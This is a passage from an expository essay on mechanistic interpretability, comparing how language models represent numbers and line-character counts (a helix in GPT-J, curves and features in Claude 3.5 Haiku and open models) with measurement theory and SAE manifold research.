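| The four circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.25 | 4.85 | 4.34 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation, more than the first nine principal components do, even though those capture the most variance possible in nine dimensions. Most of the helix's effect comes from its circles, and its line adds little. For division, multiplication and the equation, the principal components do better than the helix, so GPT-J's activations contain information about numbers that the helix misses.

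Two controls make overfitting unlikely. The helix still worked when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, but not when they shuffled the numbers before fitting.

The choice of periods is less well supported. The Fourier transform has a peak at period 2 when taken over 360 numbers but not over 361, although later experiments showed that the model uses this component. Period 100 was chosen partly because we write numbers in base 10. GPT-J's first principal component also jumps at 100, where numbers gain a third digit, so the helix describes only one- and two-digit numbers.

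### Adding 27 and 35

On a circle with period 10, each number lies 36° further round than the one before. This puts 27 at 972°, or 252° after two full turns, and 35 at 180°. Adding the angles gives 432°, or 72°, so the last digit of the sum is 2. The other circles work the same way:

| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 35 | Sum | What the sum means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The answer is even |
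| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | It is 62, or 62 plus a multiple of 100 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but the other circles separate them further, as in the small networks trained on modular addition. If the model scores answers as those networks do and all four circles count equally, the correct answer 62 scores 4, while 61 and 63 score only 1.12. The next-highest scores below 100 are 3.81, for 52 and 72, which match 62 on every circle except the one with period 100. 62 and 162 have the same position on all four circles, so the model needs the line or something else to tell them apart.

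GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, but answers that were ten too low were no more common when the last digits added up to ten or more. They suspect that the errors arise when later layers convert the sum into an answer.

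A line alone would add much less accurately than GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for sums below 100 less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. For the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per number, or 2.2 for a sum of two. If the errors follow a bell curve, such a sum is within half a unit of the right answer only about 18% of the time.

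### How strong the evidence for rotation is

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, attention moves the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position in the text, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-dimensional helix for *a* + *b* worked better in patching than the first 27 principal components of the activation at the last position.

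About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the researchers set the rest to their average values. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, most often at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the inputs with fitted periodic functions preserved about 75% of the neurons' performance.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model combines two angles. They suspect that it uses the angle-addition formulas, as small networks trained on modular addition can. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama are better evidence for this step, because each multiplies two weighted sums. Oddly, Llama is also the model in which the helix for the sum worked least well. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that Llama may use additional methods.

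It is also unclear whether positions between whole numbers mean anything. The formula gives a point for 27.5, which on the circle with period 10 lies halfway between 7 and 8. When the circle with period 100 was fitted only to numbers that don't end in 3, 93 landed between 89 and 95. This shows that the model's numbers are in order, but it doesn't test positions between whole numbers, because 93 is itself a whole number. At period 2, there is no circle to interpolate along, because whole numbers occupy only two points, one for even and one for odd.

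### Representation and uniqueness theorems

Representational measurement theory is an attempt to explain what makes numbers and lengths quantities. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave it its full form in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). *From Utility Measurement to the Representational Theory of Measurement* traces the theory's origins to research on utility that Suppes did in the 1950s.

The standard example is a set of rods. We can compare two rods by laying them side by side, and combine them by joining them end to end. Neither operation involves numbers. A representation theorem states the conditions under which we can assign a number *f* to each rod so that relations among the numbers mirror relations among the rods:

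*f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*) exactly when rod *a* is at least as long as rod *b*

*f*(*a* joined to *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*)

Luce and Suppes explain in *Representational Measurement Theory* that several of the conditions are testable. The order and grouping in which we join rods must not affect the total length. Joining the same rod to two others must not change which of them is longer, and a rod joined to a copy of itself must be longer than the rod alone. We can't directly test the condition that enough copies of a short rod eventually exceed any long one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* points out that the numbers need not identify a rod, because two rods of equal length get the same number.

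A uniqueness theorem specifies which other assignments of numbers would work equally well. For rods, we can multiply every number by the same positive constant, as when we convert metres to feet. We can't add a constant, because the number for two joined rods would no longer be the sum of their individual numbers.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens had already used permissible rescalings to classify scales. From 1932 to 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated whether anyone could measure human sensation, without agreeing. One member thought that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it means to add sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, not all of which require addition. His four types are the first four in the table. He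 did not include cyclic scales, which we need for hues and months.

| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Rescalings that preserve it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
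| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |
| Cyclic | Equal steps around a loop | Moving the starting point, reversing the direction or changing the unit | Time of day |

### Testing the helix

In a network, activations take the place of the rods, and the network's own operations take the place of laying rods side by side and joining them. We can then ask whether the network preserves the order of the numbers and equal differences between them, and whether one of its operations corresponds to addition.

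The circles don't preserve the order of the numbers. On the circle with period 10, 9 is as close to 0 as it is to 8. The line does preserve order for the numbers 0 to 99, but being able to plot it doesn't show that the network uses it to compare numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested arithmetic, not comparisons such as "which is larger, 27 or 35?"

*Equal differences.* On the helix, adding eight moves a number a fixed distance along the line and by a fixed angle around each circle, whether the starting number is 27 or 61. The same set of vectors generated the fitted activations for every number, including the held-out ones. Patching in these activations worked, which is good evidence that GPT-J represents numbers with this regularity.

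But the distance between two activations is a poor guide to the difference between the numbers. If the four circles have a radius of one and we ignore the line, the activations for numbers that differ by five are 2.85 apart, while those for numbers that differ by ten are only 0.62 apart. Pairs of numbers with the same difference may not even have activations exactly the same distance apart, because the sine at period 100 points in a similar direction to the line.

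The helix does best on addition, because the model's MLPs take the helices for *a* and *b* and produce one for *a* + *b*. But on the circles, addition fails the conditions for measuring length. On the circle with period 10, adding 8 to itself gives 6, so adding a number to itself can give a smaller one, and no number of copies will get past 9. Each circle is therefore a cyclic scale, and only the helix's linear component could make the whole a ratio scale.

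Addition determines which digit is 0, whereas the arrangement of months on a circle doesn't determine which one is January. Suppose we moved the labels one step round the circle with period 10, so that 7 was at 288°, 5 at 216° and 2 at 108°. The angles for 7 and 5 would add up to 144°, which is not the angle for 2. Adding the angles gives the right sums only if 0 is at 0°. The sums would still be right if we reversed the direction of the circle, so only a task that depends on order could determine the direction.

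The analogy with rods is imperfect. Two joined rods make another rod, which we can join to a third, but GPT-J forms the helix for a sum at a different position and in later layers than the helices for the two numbers. To test whether grouping matters, we would need to know how the model computes 27 + 35 + 8, and whether it uses the same neurons to add 8 to the first sum. Measurement theory still allows operations that work only in some cases. Luce and Suppes give the example of probabilities, which add only for events that can't happen together.

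### Brackets, table columns and orders of magnitude

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) recorded activations in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B for several ordered quantities: the depth of nested brackets, the level of indentation in Python code, the row and column of a table, and the size of numbers in web text. They averaged the activations for each value and applied PCA to the averages.

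For bracket depth and table columns, one component explained more than 90% of the variance in the middle to late layers. Numeric magnitude needed four or five components to reach 90%, with no clear order along them. SAE features for magnitude also had erratic tuning curves. In both Gemma models, several of the 20 features that varied most with magnitude responded strongly to particular values, but none rose or fell steadily as the numbers increased.

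The result for brackets is weaker than it looks. In Gemma 2 2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while depth 0 points in a different one. If ten depths sat at one point and depth 0 at another, a single component would explain all the variance without putting the ten depths in any order. So the component might mainly distinguish being inside a bracket from being outside. Some SAE features did peak at particular depths, which suggests the model makes finer distinctions. But a probe for depth scored 99% on its training examples and only 53 to 57% on new ones. Bassi and Tomar say the model can work out the depth from the bracket itself, although the same opening bracket can occur at any depth.

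Probes for table columns reached 98 to 99% accuracy on new examples, which is much better evidence that the model distinguishes the columns. Even so, a single main component would at most suggest an ordinal scale, because it wouldn't show that the step from column 2 to column 3 equals the step from column 6 to column 7.

They also replaced the three main components with those from another value. This greatly reduced the probes' accuracy, while replacing three random directions usually made almost no difference. They note that this tests what a probe can read, not what the model does. A behavioural test would be easy to design for brackets, because an opening bracket adds one to the depth and a closing bracket subtracts one. If the shift that moves an activation from depth 2 to depth 3 made the model write one more closing bracket from any starting depth in the range, that would be evidence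 of equal steps.

The numeric result doesn't contradict the helix. Bassi and Tomar labelled each number by its order of magnitude, so 100 and 999 shared a label but 999 and 1000 did not. Each of the four circles completes a whole number of turns between 100 and 999, so averaging the activations over that range would cancel all of them. The average for four-digit numbers in web text probably reflects mostly years. The study therefore shows that order of magnitude does not lie along one neat axis, but it provides little evidence about how the models represent 27 or 35.

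### Digits, logarithms and remainders

Other researchers propose alternatives to the helix, mainly that networks represent numbers as strings of digits, on a logarithmic scale, or as sets of remainders.

Levy and Geva argued in 2025 that language models represent each digit of a number on its own circle in base 10. For the last digit, this is the same as the circle with period 10. The tens digit's circle differs from the circle with period 100: it puts 39 at 108° and 40 at 144°, while the circle with period 100 puts them at 140.4° and 144°. None of the studies above tested this difference directly. The position of 93 between 89 and 95 slightly favours the circle with period 100, while the jump at 100 shows that the number of digits also matters.

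Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that the distance between a model's activations for two numbers follows their ratio rather than their difference. On this logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 50 is from 100. He gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B sentences containing 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In Llama's best-fitting layers, logarithmic distances explained 83 to 88% of the variation, and ordinary differences explained 14 to 32%. The logarithmic scale fit better in all 16 of the later layers he examined, in both models, and for durations and physical distances as well as numbers.

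But Cacioli's choice of numbers makes the circles hard to detect. Sixteen of the 26 are multiples of ten, which all have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The others are 15 and the numbers 1 to 9, which are spread around these circles. A helix would therefore put 30 and 40 much closer together than 3 and 4, which would look like compression of the larger numbers. It would not explain everything, because a helix with circles of equal size puts 1 about as far from 2 as from 9, and a logarithmic scale does not. Adding numbers such as 31, 47 and 358 would separate the effect of a helix from real compression. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the other models fitted poorly, which never happened.

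A logarithmic scale would also be of no use for addition. If we add the positions of 27 and 35, we get log 27 + log 35 = log 945, which is the position of their product. The logarithmic arrangement could still help a model judge which of two numbers is larger. Cacioli moved activations along a direction for magnitude and checked whether the models' comparisons changed. In an early layer of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern was weaker, this had four times the effect of moving in random directions, but in the later layer where the pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. Mistral had the same logarithmic pattern but did no better than chance when asked which of two written numbers was larger.

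On the remainder reading, a model represents 27 as a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 2 when divided by 5 and 7 when divided by 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether linear probes could read such remainders from language models' vectors for number words. They trained one transformer on ten billion tokens of web text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes on this model scored 96 for remainders after division by 2, 64 for 5 and 85 for 10. For 3, 7 and 9, they did little better than chance.

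Fu and colleagues also showed that a peak in the Fourier transform doesn't prove that a network can tell the remainders apart. Suppose each number from 0 to 99 has a single coordinate, equal to its last digit plus *B* times its tens digit. The peaks at period 10 and its harmonics are the same for every *B*. If *B* is 0.01, the number 27 lies at 7.02, close to 7, 17 and 37, so its last digit is easy to read. If *B* is 1, then 9, 18 and 27 all lie at 9, and we can't recover the last digit.

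In practice, an LSTM, an older type of network, had stronger peaks at period 10 than the transformer, but its probes did no better than chance. The peaks also appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The periodic peaks in GPT-J would therefore be weak evidence for a helix without the patching experiments. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) also reports that probes built from sines and cosines could read numbers in ordinary sentences in six language models, including numbers not used to fit the probes.

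Telling ten remainders apart establishes only a nominal scale. Ten unrelated directions, one for each last digit, would make this possible as well as ten points around a circle would. The scale is cyclic only if the network treats the step from 9 to 0 like the step from 3 to 4, as addition by rotation requires.

The remainders also show that networks represent something about how we write numbers, not only how large they are. A number's last digit depends on the base it is written in, and the remainders that probes can read also change with the base. Fu and colleagues trained models to add six-digit numbers in other bases. In base 15, probes could read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, instead of 2, 5 and 10 as in base 10. In base 16, Fu and colleagues found no readable remainders.

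The three readings are partly compatible. The remainder after division by ten is the last digit, and a helix can encode both this digit and the number's approximate size. The evidence is strongest for the last digit, because circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 appear across models and GPT-J uses them to add. How models represent size is less clear, since Cacioli found a logarithmic scale and Kantamneni and Tegmark found a line, but the two studies used different models and layers.

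### Whether the network or the theorist measures

One could object that GPT-J doesn't assign angles to its activations, just as a rod doesn't assign itself a length. The researchers chose the periods, fitted the vectors and decided which relations to look for, so the scale may be a feature of their description rather than of the network. Stevens's definition strengthens this objection, because he counted any assignment of numerals according to rules as measurement, and every probe would qualify.

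Representational measurement theory gives a better reply because it starts from relations that hold before anyone assigns numbers. For example, one rod is longer than another whether or not anyone measures them. In a network, the corresponding facts are about how later layers use activations. If GPT-J combines two activations into a third that leads it to answer 62, it does so regardless of how we label those activations.

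The uniqueness theorem helps to separate our choices of description from facts about the model. We can describe the circles in degrees or radians without changing any prediction about the model's answers, but we can't move 0 to another point on the circle, because the predicted sums would be wrong. Similarly, if the researchers could have imposed any arrangement they liked, a helix fitted to shuffled numbers should have worked too, but it didn't.

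This reply covers only relations that researchers have tested through the model's behaviour. It works well for addition in GPT-J, but less well for Cacioli's logarithmic distances in the later layers, which had little effect on comparisons, and for table columns, where the interventions affected only the researchers' probes. It also doesn't establish what the numbers stand for, since GPT-J would presumably add 27 and 35 in the same way if they were bus route numbers, which form only a nominal scale.

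## Character counts described as a set of features or as one curve

When GPT-J adds 27 and 35, the prompt contains both numbers, but language models also need some quantities that never appear in the text. One is the number of characters so far in the current line, which a model needs to continue text with a fixed line width, such as emails, source code and court rulings.

Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides when to break a line. They described the main steps both as interactions between separate features and as movements of curves, so the study is a good test of whether the choice of description matters.

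### The line-breaking task

In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters long. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", takes ten characters with its leading space and a full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the sentence were about element 50, "tin" would fit.

A person can see this at a glance, but the model receives only a list of tokens of different lengths, with no labels for those lengths. It has to count the characters in the line, work out the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. The researchers wrapped prose at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width.

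### Counting characters

Gurnee and colleagues began with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once. Among its ten million features, they found ten whose activity rises and falls smoothly as the character count increases. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges. At most counts two features are active, much as two curve detectors respond to an arc between their preferred orientations.

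They also averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. That figure alone is weak evidence of a special shape, because six components would capture about 91% for a random walk. When they rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the ten feature directions.

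A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, a fit that is possible even if the counts lie along a curve. The probe computes a single weighted sum, which can rise steadily along a curve, as height does on a spiral staircase. Even with this good fit, the typical error is about five characters for counts spread evenly from 1 to 150.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. In one, the researchers set the subspace of the main components to zero at one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline but had little effect elsewhere. In the other, they changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activation for 42 and adding the average for another count, much as Gupta and colleagues did with weekdays. They did this at three early layers and at the last two words, keeping the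 counts at those words six characters apart. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

Several attention heads produce the count together. In the first layer, a typical counting head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so its attention pattern roughly indicates how many tokens the line has so far. The head's output converts tokens to characters at about four each, with a correction for longer or shorter tokens. Each head's output varies along almost a straight line, but different heads shift their attention at different points, so the sum of their outputs is a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

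This account helped the researchers find inputs that disrupt the count. Some of the heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and those that disrupted the prediction most were mainly related to code.

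### Sensing the end of the line

At each newline, Haiku represents the length of the line that just ended, on a curve similar to the one for the character count. It has to compare the two curves to find out how much space is left. An attention head can do this because it computes one vector from the current position and one from each earlier position, and attends most where the dot product of the two is largest.

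In the residual stream, the directions for a character count and for a line width of the same value have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights rotate one curve almost onto the other, bringing the similarity close to 1. The match is offset, so each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These "boundary heads" therefore attend to the newline when the line is nearly full.

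As a simplified example, suppose both curves were circles with 2.4° per character, and a head rotated the count by 12°. A count of 45 would move from 108° to 120°, which is the angle for a width of 50. A count of 95 would match a width of 100 in the same way. The same weights would detect "five characters left" at any width.

A single boundary head can't measure the space left on a line, because its response rises to a peak and then falls, so two different amounts of space can produce the same response. One head responds about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku uses about three of these heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and their outputs add up to a curve with a distinct point for each amount of remaining space. Two principal components capture 92% of the curve's variance. Setting these components to zero mainly harmed the prediction of newlines, and replacing them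 with their average values for a different amount of space changed whether the model broke the line.

### Whether the next word fits

Late in the network, the remaining space on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This matters because the residual stream adds the two vectors. If both lay along one direction, 8 characters left and a 10-character word would give the same total as 10 characters left and an 8-character word, although the line should break only in the first case. With perpendicular directions, the two cases are different points in a plane, and a straight line separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

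Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average activations and tested it on real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it scored a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's wrong predictions of the next word, which the boundary can't correct. The researchers also think the full decision is more complicated, for example when the next word consists of several tokens.

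### Why one dimension is not enough

Storing a count along a straight line would be simpler, but the model would have trouble comparing the count with a width. If each is stored as one number, the dot product in an attention head is just their product, up to scaling and shifting. A count of 45 gives 2,250 with a width of 50 and 6,750 with a width of 150, so the head would attend more strongly when the line of text was further from full. No rescaling makes the product peak where the two numbers are close.

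A straight line also limits how far apart the counts can be in direction. Transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it, so mostly the activation's direction matters. All the points on a ray from the origin have the same direction, and the points on any other straight line span less than 180°, so neighbouring counts would be less than 1.2° apart on average. On one turn of a circle, the average would be 2.4°.

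At the other extreme, the model could give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction. Like the on/off format for weekdays, this would use far more dimensions and lose the order of the counts, so a small counting error could do as much harm as a large one. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping different counts apart.

### Why the curve ripples

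As two character counts get further apart, the similarity between their directions drops below zero, then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing" and derive it from fitting many points into few dimensions.

Suppose 150 points form a ring, and each should resemble only its close neighbours. The table of their similarities is circulant, like the table of co-occurrence scores for the months, so it is again a sum of cosines. If two points are *d* steps apart, let *θ* = 2.4° × *d*. Their similarity is proportional to

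*λ*₀ + 2*λ*₁ cos *θ* + 2*λ*₂ cos 2*θ* + 2*λ*₃ cos 3*θ* + ...

where each *λₖ* adds up the desired similarities, weighted by cos *kθ*. Only close neighbours contribute to these sums, and their cosines are nearly 1 when *k* is small, so the first few *λ*'s are almost equal. The constant term takes one dimension, and each cosine takes two. The best approximation in five dimensions therefore keeps the first three terms. After rescaling, the similarity is

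(1 + 2 cos *θ* + 2 cos 2*θ*) / 5

With all 75 cosines, the terms would cancel everywhere except near *θ* = 0. Two cosines cancel the constant only at particular separations, so the similarity overshoots between those separations.

| Steps apart | 0 | 15 | 30 | 44 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best five-dimensional approximation | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A five-dimensional curve without ringing | 1 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 |

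The second row shows the similarity (1 + cos *θ*)²/4, which also fits in five dimensions and never drops below zero, so a low-dimensional curve doesn't have to ring. But without ringing the peak is much wider. Neighbouring points are only 2.4° apart, the same as on a plain circle, compared with 3.4° in the first row.

The researchers also got ripples from a simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest. In three dimensions, the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the loops that Modell and colleagues found for hues and dates.

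However, the boundary heads need a curve on which one linear map moves every point forward by the same number of steps. The curve made of cosines has this property, but the curves in the simulation generally don't. The real curve is close to a sum of cosines, which explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. The match is imperfect partly because higher counts are more tightly packed.

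### Two descriptions of one representation

Gurnee and colleagues call features and manifolds "dual lenses on the same underlying object". The ten features represent the count through which of them are active and how strongly. On the curve, the count is a position, and the activation's length indicates how confident the model is. The boundary heads also have two descriptions. One lists pairs of features, such as "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" and "the current count is 35 to 50", and how strongly each pair attracts attention. The other is a rotation with an offset.

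The feature description is longer. If ten features covered the count and another ten covered the width, each head would need a table of 100 weights. The rotation replaces that table with one map between two curves. The researchers call the extra length a "complexity tax". They think the feature description is true but needlessly complicated when the model has a simpler structure.

The researchers nevertheless needed the features to find the curve. Their first attempt used only probes and patching and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They hadn't realised that the model keeps the count and the line width separate, or that the width appears only at newlines. They learned which variables to study from the features. Parametrising a curve also requires knowing what it encodes, which is easy for a count of characters but hard for many other concepts.

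Character counts are whole numbers, but ten features cover 150 of them, so most counts fall between two feature directions. Two partly active features then represent one intermediate count, rather than uncertainty between two counts. The substitution experiment supports this, because using the average activations for such counts changed the model's decision about whether to break the line. The counts therefore meet Gupta and colleagues' two conditions better than the weekdays do, although a yes-or-no decision is a coarse test of where the model places a count.

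A set of features can capture differences that a curve for the character count alone leaves out. Some of the dictionaries contained three features for the same range of about 20 to 45 characters. One responded at any line width, another mainly on wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line. A manifold that matched these features would also need a coordinate for line width.

### How SAEs divide a curve

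A larger dictionary could divide the same curve into smaller and smaller pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out when this would stop an SAE from finding rarer features. Each additional direction can either refine a common curve or represent something new, and training favours whichever reduces the error more.

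They assumed that the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+*α*), and that the error on a curve falls as *n*^−*β* when the SAE uses *n* directions to represent it. If *β* is smaller than *α*, the SAE uses most of its directions to represent common curves. In one simulation with a single curve and many yes-or-no features, an SAE with 100 million directions learned only 3 million features.

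We can roughly reproduce this with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.05, the value of *β* that Michaud and colleagues measured on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions. If an SAE uses *n* directions for the curve and *i* for other features, the last direction on the curve reduces the error by about *βn*^−(1+*β*), and the last new feature reduces it by *i*^−(1+*α*). An efficient SAE makes these two reductions equal. With 100 million directions, this happens when about 2.9 million represent other features and the remaining 97 million all describe one curve.

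The effect disappeared when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if the concept were present to different degrees. The SAE then stopped improving after about two directions per dimension, one each way along every axis, so a circle took four. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and the best argument that curves are harmless in practice, but they don't settle the question. They were also unsure what effect ripples would have.

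The character counts give some evidence on ripples. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, so they don't think the harmful effect occurs there. Two directions per dimension would give twelve for a six-dimensional curve, close to the ten features they found. But those features are bumps along the curve rather than pairs of opposite axes, so the similar numbers may be a coincidence.

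Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small group of directions spans the space that contains the manifold, and the same group is active at every point. In shattering, different directions cover separate regions of the manifold. Dilution lies between the two, with many partly redundant directions that cover overlapping regions.

They prove that a good enough SAE achieves compact capture if, among other conditions, the cosine similarity between any two of its directions is below 1/(2*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of dimensions the manifold spans. For six dimensions, the limit is 0.09. Features for neighbouring character counts have a much higher cosine similarity, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

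When Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five types on Llama 3.1 8B, they found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a manifold took far more directions than it has dimensions. Many of the features for calendar years responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others covered a decade. The last-digit features suggest that the representation of years has a periodic component, like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers, as well as a smooth curve from past to present.

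Bhalla and colleagues also argue that dilution explains why SAEs trained on the same activations can find different features, since one curve can be divided in many ways. Character counts seem to contradict this because they are divided in a stable way, but Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line anchors the first feature and so fixes the others. A ring such as hue has no start, so its features might well vary more between SAEs.

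To recover whole manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by how often they are active together or exclude one another, after adjusting for how often each is active on its own. In their tests, this separated the features for colours, days and temperatures much better than grouping by similar direction, as Engels and colleagues did. They also found a manifold they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They describe the method as a workaround, because many features respond to several things at once.

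Someone who reads features one at a time can miss what they represent as a group. For example, Goodfire found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". This doesn't show that the model uses the curve to choose rhymes. The automatic labels for the SAE features on the curve include words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" and human evolutionary history, but none of them is about rhyme. Goodfire still values SAEs because they can break down a whole model without anyone specifying what to look for.

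### What open models confirm

Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's weights, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports the closest reproduction, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe for the count (R²) | Variance in three components |
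|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Size alone doesn't explain these differences, since the largest GPT-2 did far worse than a much smaller Pythia model. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more. In the models that did well, the average activations for each count formed a smooth curve, ordered by count. The SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had hill-shaped tuning curves whose peaks covered nearly the whole range of counts. Projecting the activations onto these features' directions preserved most of the curve.

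The probes did worse than in Haiku, but the open models don't necessarily count less accurately. If the count ran exactly once around a flat circle, the angle would determine it perfectly, yet the best linear probe would have an R² of only 0.61. The probes also worked best at later layers than they did in Haiku, mostly between the third and the eleventh, and the curves needed about three components, compared with six in Haiku.

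T-Tech fitted a rotation to the curve and found that a full turn takes about 155 characters in the stronger models, close to the line width. This is weak evidence that the curve depends on the width, because any curve that goes around once over 150 counts would give a similar figure. T-Tech used only one width, so the count also determined how much space was left. Wrapping the same documents at 60 and 100 characters would separate the count from the space left. T-Tech calls its probes correlational, and it didn't test the boundary heads or the final decision.

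In their study of ordered quantities such as bracket depth, Bassi and Tomar also looked for heads that rearrange the curves. They scored each head by comparing the distances between average activations before and after applying its query weights, which read the current position. The highest score for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in two Gemma models. Qwen's high-scoring heads kept the indentation levels in order. Its heads also scored highly for the size of numbers, but they scrambled the order.

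These results show that heads in different models treat the same quantity differently, but they don't test the mechanism in Haiku. A head that only rotated one curve to match another would score zero, because rotation doesn't change the distances between points. A direct test would check whether a head lines up two curves, such as one for the count and one for the width, with an offset. The reproductions therefore support the ordered curve and its division into features in several open models, but the evidence for comparison by rotation comes only from Haiku.

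### Choosing between descriptions that predict equally well

If the features and the curve gave the same predictions for every input, no experiment could distinguish them. We could still prefer the description that is shorter or that makes it easier to predict new cases. The curve did better on both counts for the boundary heads. After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that the model would need others, because a single head can't bend its output enough, and then found them. A table of feature pairs for the first head would not have led to this prediction.

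The curve also makes it easier to change the count. To move it from 42 to 70, we can subtract the average activation for 42 and add the average activation for 70. Doing this with features means reducing some and increasing others in the proportions the curve describes. Increasing only one feature would push the activation off the curve, into states that may never occur in the model.

Features are the better choice when the variable is unknown or when a model mixes the count with something else, as in the three features for lines of different widths. Features can also describe states that a single position on the curve can't, such as when the features for 20 and 100 characters are both active, just as they can describe several arcs in one image patch.

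Researchers could use the "@@" prompts to test whether this happens. The distracted heads attend to both the newline and the inserted symbols, which imply two different starting points for the count. They could choose prompts in which the two counts are far apart and record the activation at the end of the line. If the activation lies on the curve at a single count, either one of the two or one between them, the curve is enough to describe it. If it lies off the curve, with features for both counts active, the features would capture part of the model's state that the curve leaves out.

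## Binding values to people and the symbolic notion of a variable

Claude 3.5 Haiku stores its character count and the line width along mostly different directions, which keeps them separate. That works because the model always uses the same few quantities. It can't reserve directions in advance for every person a text might mention, so it must have another way to handle a text like "Ann's appointment is on Monday and Bob's is on Wednesday. When is Bob's?"

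Each position on the ring of weekdays represents a day but doesn't indicate whose day it is. If Ann's appointment is on Monday, at (1, 0), and Bob's is on Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97), adding the two positions gives (0.78, 0.97), which points in the direction of Tuesday. Swapping their days gives the same sum. Keeping track of which value belongs to which thing is known as the binding problem.

### A quantity and a slot

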